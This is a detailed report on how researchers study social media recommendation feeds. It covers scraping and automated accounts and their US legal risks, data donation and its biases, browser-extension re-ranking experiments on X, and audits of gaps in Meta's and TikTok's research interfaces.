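Platforms try to detect automated accounts, and the ones they catch drop out of a study's sample. Of the 567 runs that Ibrahim and colleagues started on TikTok, only 323 were usable. Some accounts were lost to bot detection or internet failures, and the researchers dropped pairs in which the accounts had watched too few videos. If TikTok was quicker to catch some kinds of account than others, the remaining accounts may differ from the original group. The team had planned to continue until after the presidential inauguration in January 2025 but had to stop early because TikTok stepped up its detection after November 11.

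YouTube has also become less tolerant of automated collection. Zheng and colleagues report that it slows or blocks internet addresses that send too many automated queries. The free program they use to download sound and metadata has become unreliable because YouTube changed how it delivers video. They say they repeatedly have to adapt to such changes, which has interrupted their regular sampling.

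Companies have real reasons to restrict scraping and automated accounts. Automated traffic costs money to serve, fake accounts can spread spam or propaganda, and scrapers can copy personal information in bulk. Zheng and colleagues attribute YouTube's stricter blocking partly to companies that scrape the site for AI training data, and do not think public-interest researchers are the likely target.

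They reply that researchers need some methods that do not depend on a company's consent. A company that grants access can attach conditions or withdraw it, and researchers who fear losing it may avoid critical questions. Outsiders also cannot check whether the data a company supplies are complete unless they can collect some independently.

This is a strong argument for allowing research by scraping, but it doesn't solve the privacy problem. Random sampling is especially likely to turn up videos that people posted for a few friends or relatives. Zheng and colleagues therefore publish totals and a dataset stripped of anything that could identify a video, and reserve the full samples for researchers who apply and accept privacy terms. A company might reasonably ask for similar safeguards, but privacy seems a weak reason to prohibit scraping by researchers who already have them.

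### Legal risk in the United States

Most large platforms forbid unauthorised scraping and fake accounts in their terms of service. In the United States, researchers who break those terms mainly worry about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law with criminal penalties, and civil suits for breach of contract.

Worry about the federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, has receded since *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). The Supreme Court held that a police sergeant who looked up a licence plate in a police database for money had not violated the Act, because he was entitled to use the database and the Act does not punish people for using their access with a bad motive. The Court left open whether a contract alone, without a password or other technical barrier, can put part of a computer off limits.

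The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, applied this reasoning to scraping in *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022). It found that hiQ, a data company, had probably not broken the law by copying LinkedIn profiles that anyone could view without logging in. Researchers who use test accounts do log in, and their main legal support comes from a lower court. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal judge in Washington, D.C., ruled that researchers would not commit a crime under the Act merely by creating false profiles on job sites to test for discrimination.

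Contract law is a greater threat. Later in 2022, a district court ruled that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping and by using fake accounts, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment. But a judge held in January 2024 that Meta's terms did not forbid scraping public pages while logged out, in a suit Meta had brought against Bright Data, a firm that sells scraped data. Techdirt's *Musk's ExTwitter Fumbles Copyright Law, Loses Data Scraping Lawsuit* (2024) reported that X lost a scraping suit in May 2024, partly on copyright grounds. A researcher who guesses video addresses without logging in is therefore safer than one who runs hundreds of fake accounts and accepts the terms for each one.

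X's suit against the Center for Countering Digital Hate is the case that most concerns researchers. The nonprofit had scraped tweets for reports on hate speech and disinformation, and X sued in July 2023, accusing it of a "scare campaign" to drive away advertisers. In March 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed the suit, writing that it was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech" (Kolodny, *Lawsuit filed by Elon Musk's X against non-profit CCDH thrown out*).

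X's case was weak because its claimed losses came from advertisers reading the reports, not from the scraping itself. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Federal Judge Dismisses Elon Musk's X Corp's Lawsuit Against Nonprofit Researchers* describes the brief that the institute filed with civil-liberties groups, which argued that companies should not be able to use contract claims to recover damages for harm to their reputation. The dismissal protects critics from one kind of lawsuit but did not establish a right to scrape.

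X appealed, and the Ninth Circuit had heard the case by October 2026. Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* reports that one judge questioned X's claim for contract damages and another doubted that the defendants could be liable for publishing true information. No ruling had been reported by early December 2026.

Researchers may have more legal freedom to scrape elsewhere. The European Commission has objected to X's ban on scraping by researchers who qualify for access under the DSA, and some proposals outside the EU would protect public-interest scrapers from lawsuits. In the United States, X has tried to make its losses easier to prove. In November 2024 it added a clause to its terms that sets damages at $15,000 for every million posts a person views or collects in a day beyond the first million.

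## Data donated by users and experiments in their browsers

Scripted test accounts can't show what real people receive, so many researchers ask people to donate their own data. A donor can download a file of past activity from the platform and share it with researchers, or install software that records what appears on screen from then on. This software can also rearrange a feed, which lets researchers run some ranking experiments without the company's help.

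### Files that users request from the platform

Article 15 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to a copy of the personal data that a company holds on them. Article 20 covers only data that they have provided to the company, but it requires a machine-readable format and lets them pass the data to someone else. Regulators count records of a person's activity as provided data, but not what the company infers about them. The company normally has a month to respond to a request, and large platforms have built automated tools for downloading the data.

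A donor chooses a format and a time period in the platform's settings, waits for the file and downloads it. These steps vary by platform, and *Do you have two minutes to talk about your data* (Keusch, Pankowska and colleagues, 2024) advises researchers to guide people through them. The donor then opens the file in a tool such as Port, which runs in the browser and extracts only the records the study needs. The donor can search those records, delete any and submit the rest.

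Other systems have participants make these choices earlier. CANDOR, described in *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* (2026), lets participants select data types and time periods. It stores the selection with the file so that researchers can distinguish withheld records from those missing for other reasons.

The donated files give only a partial record of what users saw. TikTok's viewing history gives a link and a time for each video, so researchers have to look up the video itself, which they can't do if it has since been deleted. The histories also cover limited periods. According to *Longitudinal Data Donation Behavior and Data Omission across Four Social Media Platforms*, they typically cover three months on TikTok and seven days on Instagram, while YouTube lets users decide how much to keep. A study comparing all three platforms can therefore cover only one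 week, unless donors repeatedly request new files.

### Software that records the feed

A browser extension reads the data that a platform sends to the page. It can save every post in the feed, in order, with the public counts beneath it, and time how long each post stays on screen. The extension used for *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* collected 196 million items from its volunteers' feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X over six months, along with 84 million likes, shares and other actions. Researchers therefore had both these volunteers' engagement and much of the missing denominator, the items they were shown.

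Browser extensions do not work inside phone apps, but screen recorders do. Stanford University's Human Screenome Project, for example, has used software that takes a screenshot of a volunteer's phone every five seconds. Screenshots cover every app, but researchers have to extract the text and pictures from millions of images, some of which show private messages.

| Record | Downloaded file | Browser extension |
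|---|---|---|
| Items shown | Often only those watched or opened | Every post that loads in the feed |
| Position in the feed | No | Yes |
| Time on screen | Rarely | Yes, if the researchers program it |
| Activity before the study | Yes, from days to years | No |
| Use of phone apps | Yes | No |
| Posts the system considered but did not show | No | No |
| Predicted reactions and ranking scores | No | No |

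The limits in the last two rows apply to every study of this kind. Donated data can show what a ranking system delivered to a person, but not what it rejected or why.

Some groups keep a standing panel of donors so that each new study doesn't have to recruit its own. The largest such effort in the United States is the National Internet Observatory at Northeastern University, which the National Science Foundation funds. Its volunteers install a browser extension, phone apps or both, and answer surveys. Approved researchers analyse the records in a secure computing environment and may not copy the data out of it. A panel that is already running when a platform changes its feed has records from before the change, which a team that starts recruiting afterwards can't get. But if the panel is unrepresentative, every study that uses it is affected.

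### How few people donate

Most people who say they would donate their data don't end up doing so. In a study of more than 900 German Facebook users, Keusch and colleagues found that about 80% were willing to give their files, but only around a third of those succeeded in donating them. *What do people do online*, a set of researchers' workshop notes, puts willingness at 52% to 79% and actual donation at 12% to 37%.

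The German study of TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram tracked data donation over two waves. At the end of a survey in August and September 2024, it offered people €5 for the first file they donated and €3 for each further one. It repeated the request about six months later.

| Step | People | Share of those asked |
|---|---|---|
| Finished the 2024 survey and used at least one of the four platforms | 2,318 | 100% |
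| Donated at least one usable file | 297 | 12.8% |
| Donated and deleted nothing | 257 | 11.1% |
| Donated again in 2025 | 95 | 4.1% |

The last figure is somewhat too low because Facebook changed the structure of its files during the second round, and the researchers' program could not read an unknown number of them. Recorded Facebook donors fell from 104 to 37, and it is not known how much of that fall was due to fewer people donating. Researchers who rely on these files have no control over such changes. The course notes *Introduction to Data Donation* also describe problems with poorly documented fields, unexplained gaps and files in several languages.

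Deletions did limited damage to research on exposure. Donors mainly removed items with a readable meaning, such as comments, searches and the names of people they followed, and none deleted any TikTok viewing history. But the few who deleted data often removed most of a record. Instagram donors who deleted something removed an average of 68% to 93% of the affected records, depending on the round. They were also about six years younger than other donors.

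A small sample is a nuisance, but a researcher can live with it. It is worse if people who donate differ from people who don't in the very thing the study measures. Let p be a person's chance of donating and Y the quantity of interest. Each person contributes to the donated sample in proportion to p, so the average among donors tends towards mean(pY) ÷ mean(p). Subtracting the true average, mean(Y), gives

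bias = Cov(p, Y) ÷ mean(p)

where Cov(p, Y), the covariance, equals mean(pY) − mean(p) × mean(Y). It is positive if people with high values of Y are more likely to donate and negative if they are less likely.

Suppose researchers want to know how many conspiracy videos people see in a month. Half the population trusts researchers, sees 20 such videos and has a 20% chance of donating. The other half is distrustful, sees 60 and has a 5% chance. The true average is 40 and the average chance of donating is 12.5%, close to the rate in the German study. Then

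- mean(pY) = (0.20 × 20 + 0.05 × 60) ÷ 2 = 3.5
- Cov(p, Y) = 3.5 − 0.125 × 40 = −1.5
- bias = −1.5 ÷ 0.125 = −12

Donors would report 28 videos on average, and the study would miss 30% of the exposure. Recruiting ten times as many people in the same way would make the estimate more precise but leave the bias unchanged. Raising participation helps if it reaches both groups. If their chances of participating were 32.5% and 17.5%, the covariance would stay the same but the average chance would rise to 25%, so the bias would shrink to −6 videos.

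These numbers are invented, but Keusch and colleagues did find a link with trust. People who trusted researchers more were more willing to donate and more likely to succeed in donating, while people who trusted Facebook more were less likely to succeed. Researchers usually try to correct a sample by giving extra weight to under-represented ages or education levels. This removes the bias only if, among people of the same age and education, the chance of donating is unrelated to Y. In the example, weighting would not reduce the bias if trusting and distrustful people had the same mix of ages and education levels.

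### Re-ranking X in the browser

An extension that can read a feed can also rewrite it before the user sees it. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, used such an extension on X, without the company's involvement, to test whether hostile political posts make Americans colder towards the other party. The study ran for ten days during the 2024 election campaign, and 1,256 Democrats and Republicans who used X completed it.

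Whenever a participant opened the For You feed, the extension sent the posts to the researchers' server. A language model scored each political post on eight traits, including support for partisan violence, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. The researchers treated a post as hostile if it had at least four of the eight. The server then returned the feed in its new order, which delayed the feed by about three seconds when it first opened. Hostile posts made up about 11% of what participants saw before any change to their feeds.

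The team ran two experiments side by side, each with its own randomly assigned control group. For three days everyone saw their normal feed. For the next seven, one treated group had its hostile posts pushed far down, and the other had extra hostile posts that matched its own politics moved in. The earlier version of the study, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), reports these effects relative to the control groups, with 95% confidence intervals in parentheses:

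| | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts added |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Exposure to hostile posts | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth towards the other party (0 to 100), day after the study | +2.11 (0.15 to 4.06) | −2.48 (−4.79 to −0.17) |
| The same question, asked inside the feed | +3.24 (1.21 to 5.27) | −2.56 (−4.53 to −0.59) |
| Anger (0 to 100), asked inside the feed | −5.05 (−7.68 to −2.42) | +5.13 (2.05 to 8.22) |

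The effects were similar for supporters of both parties. Sadness moved in the same directions as anger, but after the experiment neither emotion differed significantly from its level in the control group. About 74% of participants noticed no effect of the extension on their use of X, which makes it less likely that they gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

Stanford University's *Social media research tool lowers the political temperature* (2025) compares the two-point gain with about three years of change in American attitudes. This makes the effect sound more lasting than the data can show, because the final survey came only a day after the study ended. Both confidence intervals for that survey also come close to zero. Still, one experiment showed people more hostile posts and the other showed fewer, and they got opposite results, as expected if hostile posts affect how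 people feel.

X's own system still selected which posts reached each participant, and the researchers never saw the full pool it selected from. When they wanted to add hostile posts, they had to use ones from other participants' feeds. They also could not modify the phone app, so they told participants to use X only in a desktop browser.

That requirement and the need for a political feed shaped the sample. About 5,600 people began the screening and half got the extension working; many of the rest were on phones or unsupported browsers. The team then dropped the quarter or so whose feeds were less than 5% political. Of the people who began the screening, 22% finished the study. Random assignment makes the treated and control groups comparable, but the volunteers may still differ from other X users. The bias formula still applies, with Y now standing for the effect on each person. If hostile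 posts affect politically engaged desktop users more than others, the average effect across all X users is smaller than two points.

The published data for *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* show some of what an extension can record about engagement: time spent, posts viewed, posts viewed for at least a second, likes and reposts. The researchers found no significant effect on any of the engagement measures they tested, but acknowledge that a larger study might find a small one.

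*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* tested the method on Facebook and Reddit as well as X for six months around the same election. It randomly assigned people to their normal feeds or to one of five alternative ranking systems, including one that moved up posts likely to appeal across party lines and one that inserted reliable news. Together, the alternative systems narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other party by about 1.5 degrees out of 100. The study's main index of polarization changed by 0.03 standard deviations, which is very small. Active time rose by about 20 seconds a day on X but fell by a similar amount on Facebook and by less on Reddit. Three of the ten outcomes the researchers had chosen in advance changed significantly.

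The longer study also lost more people. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and completed a survey, and 3,739 answered the last survey. Those who left did not differ significantly from those who stayed. Like Piccardi and colleagues' study, it covered only desktop browsers. So did the experiment in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026), which hid toxic posts from some of its 664 users for six weeks. Participants in such studies can still see their usual feeds on their phones, which probably makes the measured effects too small.

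### Switching X's own ranking on and off

These experiments tested systems that the researchers designed. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on X's own system. In 2023 X let users choose between the ranked For You tab and the chronological Following tab, so the researchers needed no extension to change people's feeds. They randomly assigned each participant to one of the tabs and paid them to use it.

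The polling firm YouGov recruited active X users in the United States. In July 2023 the researchers assigned 6,043 of them to the ranked or the chronological feed with equal probability, and 4,965 completed the final survey about seven weeks later. Before the study, 76% had been using the ranked feed and 24% the chronological one. The researchers analysed these two groups separately, and the results differed substantially.

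Among the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed, those assigned to the ranked feed moved to the political right of those who stayed on the chronological one. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues important to Republicans, such as immigration and crime, 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. An index of all the policy and news questions moved by 0.12 standard deviations (0.04 to 0.21), and engagement rose by 0.14.

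Switching ranking off changed none of this for the 3,759 people who had started on the ranked feed. The index moved by 0.02 standard deviations, well within the range expected by chance. Neither group changed their party or their feelings about the two parties.

The researchers' explanation is that ranking changes whom people follow. Participants who switched to the ranked feed became 0.18 standard deviations more likely to follow conservative activists. Posts from those accounts also appear in the chronological feed, so people who later turn ranking off keep seeing them. If this is right, an experiment that only turns ranking off will show no political effect even where ranking has had one.

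Gauthier and colleagues did use an extension to see what the two feeds contained. It saved the first 100 posts that a participant would see under each setting. The ranked feed contained about 20% more conservative posts and 3% more liberal ones than the chronological feed. It also had 58% fewer posts by news organisations and 27% more by political activists.

Although participants were offered extra pay, only 599 people, or 12% of the final sample, ran the extension at the end of the study. For everyone else, the researchers relied on self-reports of whether they had stuck to their assigned feed. About 85% reported doing so always or most of the time, and the observed rate among those with the extension was 89%. X could also have changed its ranking during the seven weeks without telling anyone.

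The effect is more certain than the explanation for the difference between the two groups. People on the chronological feed had chosen it, and they were older, whiter and better educated than the rest. Adjusting for these traits did not change the results, but the researchers acknowledge that an unmeasured trait, such as a desire for control, might make these people respond differently. A stronger test would take people who had never used ranking, switch it on for a random half and later switch it off again, which only X could easily do for new accounts.

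The two X experiments tested very different changes, so their results do not necessarily conflict. Piccardi and colleagues changed only how many hostile posts people saw, which changed feelings about the other party. Gauthier and colleagues swapped one ordinary feed for another that differed in many ways at once, which did not change those feelings. CSMaP's *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025), from a research centre at New York University, adds that later changes by a platform may invalidate an experiment's findings. The 2023 result is therefore good evidence about X in 2023, but weaker evidence about the system X runs now.

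### Facebook's disputes with two donation projects

Donors can consent for themselves but not for the other people in their data. A feed contains friends' posts and photographs, and a downloaded file may list followers' names. In 2021 Facebook raised this objection to two projects that recorded what volunteers saw.

Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy ran the Ad Observatory at New York University to study political advertising. Thousands of volunteers installed its browser extension, Ad Observer, which copied the advertisements Facebook showed them and Facebook's explanation of why each one had appeared. Facebook's public archive did not include that targeting information. In October 2020 the company demanded that the university stop the collection, and in August 2021 it disabled the researchers' accounts. They also lost access to CrowdTangle and to the interface for the advertising archive. Edelson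 said this effectively ended the work.

Facebook argued that the extension scraped data about people who had never installed it, including names and links to profiles, and that research did not justify breaking its privacy rules. It also cited its obligations under a 2019 privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. The researchers replied that the only other people in their data were advertisers, who had paid to show their names to the public. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had reviewed the extension's code and said it respected users' privacy. Two days after the suspension, a senior official at the commission wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the settlement did not stop Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest.

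The researchers had a much stronger argument in this dispute. Facebook had good reason to worry about one user consenting for others, because in the Cambridge Analytica scandal an app with a few hundred thousand users had collected data on tens of millions of their friends. But an extension that copies paid advertisements poses little risk of that kind.

The argument had more force in the second case, because Instagram feeds contain ordinary people's posts. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit in Berlin, had recruited about 1,500 volunteers since March 2020 to record their feeds. An early analysis of posts by a set of content creators found that pictures of people in swimwear or underwear, or of bare-chested men, appeared in 21% of the creators' posts but in 30% of those shown to volunteers. Facebook called the research flawed.

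In May 2021 Facebook told AlgorithmWatch that the project broke Facebook's ban on automated collection and the GDPR, since people in the feeds had not consented. AlgorithmWatch answered that its server deleted those people's data on arrival, and that anyone could confirm this from the published code. It believed Facebook was threatening legal action, which Facebook denied, and decided it could not afford a court case. It closed the project that July and deleted the data it had collected, so no court or regulator ruled on whether the safeguards were good enough.

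Researchers can also protect people by limiting what they publish. Gauthier and colleagues released their survey answers but withheld account names, the text of posts and the lists of accounts that participants followed. Piccardi and colleagues removed participants' ages because the archive that holds their data allows at most three demographic traits per person. Without the posts, however, another team can't check whether the language model labelled them correctly.

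## Research interfaces run by the companies

Researchers can apply to a company for data instead of recruiting volunteers or breaking the platform's terms. Meta, TikTok and X each run an interface that returns public posts, comments and account details, along with totals such as likes and views. None of these interfaces shows which users saw a post. Each company decides which posts and fields to include, and audits have found large gaps in the data.

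### The Meta Content Library

Meta opened its Content Library in 2023 and closed CrowdTangle the following year. According to Meta, the library covers public posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, and updates in public WhatsApp channels. People at universities and at non-profit organisations that have research as a main purpose or core activity can apply through Meta's portal. A French body, the Secure Data Access Center, reviews the applications.

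Approved researchers can search Meta's library on a website by criteria such as keyword, account or date. They can read all the results but download only posts by larger accounts, which on Instagram are those that are verified or have at least 25,000 followers. Meta leaves out content from China, North Korea, South Korea and Togo, and may leave out age-restricted posts. It gives no view count for posts with fewer than 100 views.

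For larger studies, researchers write programs that query the library's API. They must work in a secure environment and may not copy the data out of it. Meta's own environment is free, but according to Meta's *Frequently asked questions*, researchers may not bring other datasets into it. A team that has collected feeds from volunteers therefore can't combine them with the library's data there.

The alternative is an enclave run by the Social Media Archive (SOMAR) at the University of Michigan. Teams can share files there and, after a review, export code, graphs and summary tables. SOMAR (2026) charges $371 a month, plus a one-time fee of $1,000 for users who joined after June 2026, so a new user who works there for two years would pay about $9,900. Everyone on a project has to use the same environment.

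### TikTok's two levels of access

TikTok offers its Research API to academics in the United States, the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada. TikTok's *Research Tools* also lists academics and non-profits in Brazil who study young people's safety online. Applicants have to disclose their funding and show that their project has passed an ethical review, and TikTok says it typically answers within four weeks.

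TikTok gives non-profit groups in the EU that are not academic institutions a more restrictive tool than its API, the Virtual Compute Environment. According to *TikTok's Research API* (Entrena-Serrano, Degeling and colleagues, 2025), researchers write and run their analysis on TikTok's system, where the company can monitor everything they do, and TikTok employees check the results of larger queries before releasing them. The researchers receive only aggregated results, for up to 100,000 items. An election-monitoring group, for instance, could count the videos that used a hashtag but couldn't get a list of them. Unlike the API, the environment does allow analysis of posts by minors.

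Of the companies that Democracy Reporting International's *Overview of Platform Data Access Mechanisms (2025)* compared, only TikTok separated academics from civil society in this way. The organisation is a civil society group, so the rule affects it directly, but its complaint is reasonable because TikTok lets academics obtain the same kind of public data without the strict security controls that it says apply to the environment.

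### X's prices and its free access for researchers

Anyone can buy data from X. Duong (2026), in *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model*, reports that the company has dropped its flat plans of $200 and $5,000 a month. TweetScout's *What the X (Twitter) API Actually Costs in 2026* (2026), a page by a company selling a competing service, gave the new price in March as half a cent per post. At that price a million posts cost $5,000, the same as under the old top plan, but a student who needs 10,000 posts pays $50. Customers who want more than 3 million posts a month have to negotiate a contract.

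X also takes applications from researchers who qualify for access under the DSA, but it has rejected most of them. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) cites an acceptance rate of 4.7% for May 2024, taken from a European Commission decision that US lawmakers published. X told the Commission that three employees, all part-time, assessed the requests. According to more recent tracking by the Weizenbaum Institute, reported in *Assessing the Operation of EU Social Media Data Access Mechanisms* (Bruns, 2026), X rejected about three quarters of applications, while TikTok approved about three quarters.

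Some researchers have gone to court. In February 2026 a Berlin appeals court ordered X to give Democracy Reporting International quota-free access until the end of June for a study of the Hungarian election. X has since promised the Commission that it will give eligible researchers free access and decide on applications faster. It has until mid-January 2027 to do so.

### Quotas and deletion duties

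| | Meta Content Library | TikTok Research API | X, pay per use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quota | 500,000 records per researcher in any seven days | 1,000 requests and 100,000 records a day | 3 million posts a month |
| Price | Free in Meta's environment; $371 a month in Michigan | No fee listed | About $0.005 per post |
| Deletion | Meta wipes its environment every month | Refresh data every 30 days and delete what has gone | Within 24 hours of a written request |

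TikTok's Virtual Compute Environment limits researchers to 5,000 records a day while they are testing their programs. TikTok also wants to see publications seven days in advance to check for privacy risks. Meta says it does not review manuscripts based only on the library, but Democracy Reporting International interpreted the December 2025 terms as requiring researchers to submit drafts.

Someone who takes down a post probably doesn't want strangers to keep analysing it, so the companies have a good reason to require researchers to delete their copies. But a second team can't check a study if the first had to delete part of its data. *Harnessing big data hindered by bias* (Bai and Gu, 2026) counts such requirements among the constraints on valid and repeatable research. In November 2025, Meta introduced a snapshot feature, which its *Making Research Easier* (2025) presents as a way for researchers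 to reproduce an analysis.

### Looking for posts that a feed had shown

Bekavac and Mayer tested Meta's and TikTok's interfaces by recording the posts that two test accounts received and then looking for those posts through the interfaces. Both accounts posed as adult men in Switzerland. One followed American political accounts on Instagram and scrolled through the Explore feed from July 16 to November 6, 2024, during the US presidential campaign. The other followed German political accounts on TikTok and scrolled through the For You feed from January 8 to February 25, 2025, around the German federal election. A language model scored each post for relevance, and the accounts liked the high-scoring ones to attract more of them. In over 200 hours, the accounts collected more than 4,000 posts, along with all the data the services sent to the browser.

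Between March and June 2025, the researchers searched for these posts in the Meta Content Library and the TikTok Research API. They found about 50% of the Instagram posts and 75% of the TikTok posts. For those posts, the interfaces supplied 42% of the data fields that Instagram had sent to the browser and 17% of those TikTok had sent.

Explore and For You recommend only posts from public accounts, so all the missing posts were public when they were recommended. Bekavac and Mayer sort the losses into three kinds: excluded posts, removed metadata and limits on use.

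### Excluded posts and the follower threshold

Meta excludes many posts because their authors have too few followers. Meta has lowered the threshold for personal Instagram accounts three times, starting from 50,000 in January 2024. Bekavac and Mayer calculated how much of their Instagram feed came from accounts below each later threshold.

| Minimum followers | In force from | Posts from smaller accounts | Posts remaining |
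|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | April 2024 | 49.35% | 50.65% |
| 1,000 | November 2024 | 11.45% | 88.55% |
| 100 | November 2025 | 2.47% | 97.53% |

Under the old threshold, a researcher could see only accounts with at least 25,000 followers and would have missed about half of what this user saw, because Instagram's ranking system often recommends posts by small accounts to people who don't follow them.

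These percentages probably overstate how much the rule removed from searches. Meta applies the threshold only to personal accounts, and its library has included business and creator accounts of any size since at least January 2024. The 49.35% figure is more accurate for downloads, where Meta still requires every unverified Instagram account to have 25,000 followers.

The threshold's effect on the main result is also unclear. When the researchers ran their searches in 2025, the minimum was already 1,000 followers, which could have excluded at most 11.45% of the posts. Yet they report finding only about half. Either deletions, accounts that had become private and failed searches account for the rest, or the 50% reflects the older threshold, whose effect it matches almost exactly. The paper does not divide the loss among its causes, so the 50% is not a reliable measure of the library's coverage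 today.

Some searches may have failed because Meta replaces the normal identifiers of posts and accounts with its own. Bekavac and Mayer had to find each author by username and then search for the words of the caption. They checked by hand 79 posts without captions and 35 whose captions were not unique. A post could still have looked missing if its author had since edited the caption or changed username. TikTok accepts a video's normal identifier, so the matching there was exact.

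Both interfaces also miss short-lived posts. TikTok can take 48 hours to add a new video, and Meta can take up to four days to add posts from a new account. Bekavac and Mayer conclude that researchers get no live streams or stories (posts that vanish after 24 hours). They say the same of stories that users have saved to their profiles as highlights, but Meta's changelog shows that the company added those in November 2024. The test accounts did not record stories or live streams, so the audit does not measure how much of a typical user's viewing they make up.

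The coverage figures also depend on what counts as public. Bekavac and Mayer include everything a service sends to the device of someone viewing a public post, whether or not it appears on screen. Meta uses a narrower definition that excludes age-restricted posts. There is good reason to treat a post as public if Instagram has recommended it to strangers, even if the person who posted it has only 80 followers and may not expect to appear in a research archive. The case for treating hidden fields as public is weaker, because users never see them.

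### Posts that disappear

Deleted posts cause survivorship bias, which arises when a study includes only cases that lasted long enough to be counted. If a platform removes most false claims about an election within a week, a researcher who collects posts a month later will find few of those claims, even if millions of people saw them.

Bekavac and Mayer repeatedly checked whether the TikTok posts from their feed were still online. On February 17, 2025, 17.7% were gone, and by March 4, 23.3% were. Depending on the date of the check, 33% to 42% of the missing posts had passed 100,000 plays, and 7% to 10% had passed a million.

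Political posts disappeared much more often than others. On March 4, 53.57% of them were still online, compared with 79.15% of the rest. Political posts had made up 9.7% of the original feed, so their share of the surviving posts was

(0.097 × 0.536) ÷ 0.767 ≈ 6.8%

Even an interface that returned every surviving post would therefore have understated the political share of this feed by almost a third.

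For TikTok, "political" has a narrow meaning here. The researchers instructed the language model to score how strongly a post promoted the far-right AfD and to give zero to posts that rejected it. The result may therefore describe posts about one party better than political posts in general.

The audit also can't show why the posts disappeared. Bekavac and Palmieri (2026), in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, say the posts had often been removed for violating TikTok's terms. But Steel and colleagues, who collected nearly every TikTok post from one hour, concluded that users make most deletions themselves. Political accounts might also have deleted posts after the election on February 23.

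Most of the TikTok posts that the API did not return could have gone offline. About 77% of the posts were still online in early March, and the researchers found about 75% through the API between March and June. This comparison is not in the paper, but it suggests that the API returned nearly all the posts in this feed that were still online.

### Missing labels

The metadata figures are based on limited evidence. TikTok's 17% comes from a July 2023 count by other researchers, when the API offered 32 fields and the website received 186. Instagram's 42% comes from a single post, for which 100 of 236 fields were available. The website version of Meta's library showed only 14.

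Bekavac and Mayer acknowledge that many fields may be useless for research. A field listed as missing may also still be available under another name. They list Instagram's label for paid partnerships as missing, but Democracy Reporting International found that Meta supplies labels for sponsored content on Instagram.

More importantly, several of the missing fields appear to record the outcome of a safety review, obstacles to sharing a post, or how Instagram detected AI-generated content. The researchers inferred this from the fields' names, since Meta doesn't document the fields. If they are right, a researcher using the library may see that a post had few views but not whether people ignored it or Meta limited its reach.

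### What researchers can do within the quotas

The two test accounts received 200 to 300 posts a day in about an hour of scrolling. Looking up 250 posts a day in Meta's library, with one search per post, takes 1,750 searches a week. Bekavac and Mayer report that Meta allowed 1,000 searches a week, which is not enough to follow one person's feed. Meta's current list of limits omits that cap but still includes the 500,000-record limit.

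Collecting comments uses up that quota quickly. The most commented post in the audit had about 3.2 million comments, which would take one researcher six weeks to collect. Meta would delete the researcher's files at least once in that time.

TikTok allows 1,000 requests a day. Its quota looks more generous because researchers can ask for 100 videos in each request, which in principle is enough to look up the daily feeds of 400 people. But Entrena-Serrano and colleagues found that if some videos in a request were no longer public, the API could also fail to return others that were still public. To be sure of their results, they had to request videos one at a time, which reduced the number of feeds they could look up each day to four.

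### Missing videos and wrong counts on TikTok

Entrena-Serrano and colleagues, most of whom work for the research group AI Forensics, came across gaps in the API while requesting details of about 260,000 videos listed in donated TikTok data. At first, the API returned nothing for 70,239 of them. By scraping TikTok and repeating their requests, the researchers found that about 36% of these missing videos were deleted or not public, and the API eventually returned another 18%. The remaining 46%, or one in eight of all the videos listed, were public, but the API never returned them.

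Just over half of the videos missing from the API's results were advertisements or came from creators in Canada, whose videos are excluded according to TikTok's documentation. The researchers could not explain the rest, nearly 6% of the whole sample, although some may have shown minors. The API also returned nothing for a video by TikTok's chief executive about a possible US ban, which had more than 30 million views.

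This gap among public videos is larger than Bekavac and Mayer's TikTok results suggest, possibly because the donated histories contained more advertisements and Canadian videos than one feed trained on German politics. In a second test, Entrena-Serrano and colleagues took ten random videos from each of 339 creators who had appeared in Germany's For You feed in May 2025. The API returned all ten for 69.3% of the creators and none for 1.5%, including the British newspaper The Sun, which has 30 million followers.

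Earlier studies had found other faults. *What we can learn from TikTok through its Research API* (2024) reports that requests for random videos from each month of a six-year period returned far fewer than requested, especially for 2018. Cybersecurity for Democracy's *Issues with the TikTok Research API and its effect on researchers* reports server errors that blocked data from periods of a few days to months, mostly in 2021 and 2022. Missing videos are easier to overlook than error messages, because researchers who search by hashtag don't know how many results to expect.

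Wrong counts are also hard to notice. *WhichTok?* (2026) cites an audit by Pearson and colleagues that found some public videos were missing. The audit also found inaccurate figures in the API's data. TikTok appeared to fix that problem in September 2024, but by then researchers had already used the API to study that year's European Parliament elections. According to TikTok's *Frequently Asked Questions*, searches use archived data, in which view counts can take up to ten days to update, so the API is a poor tool for studying how a video spreads in its first hours.

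Entrena-Serrano and colleagues sent TikTok examples of the missing videos and their report before publishing it in June 2025. TikTok agreed to a meeting but had given no public explanation by then. The researchers set up a public web page that checks daily whether the API returns ten popular videos, including one by Taylor Swift.

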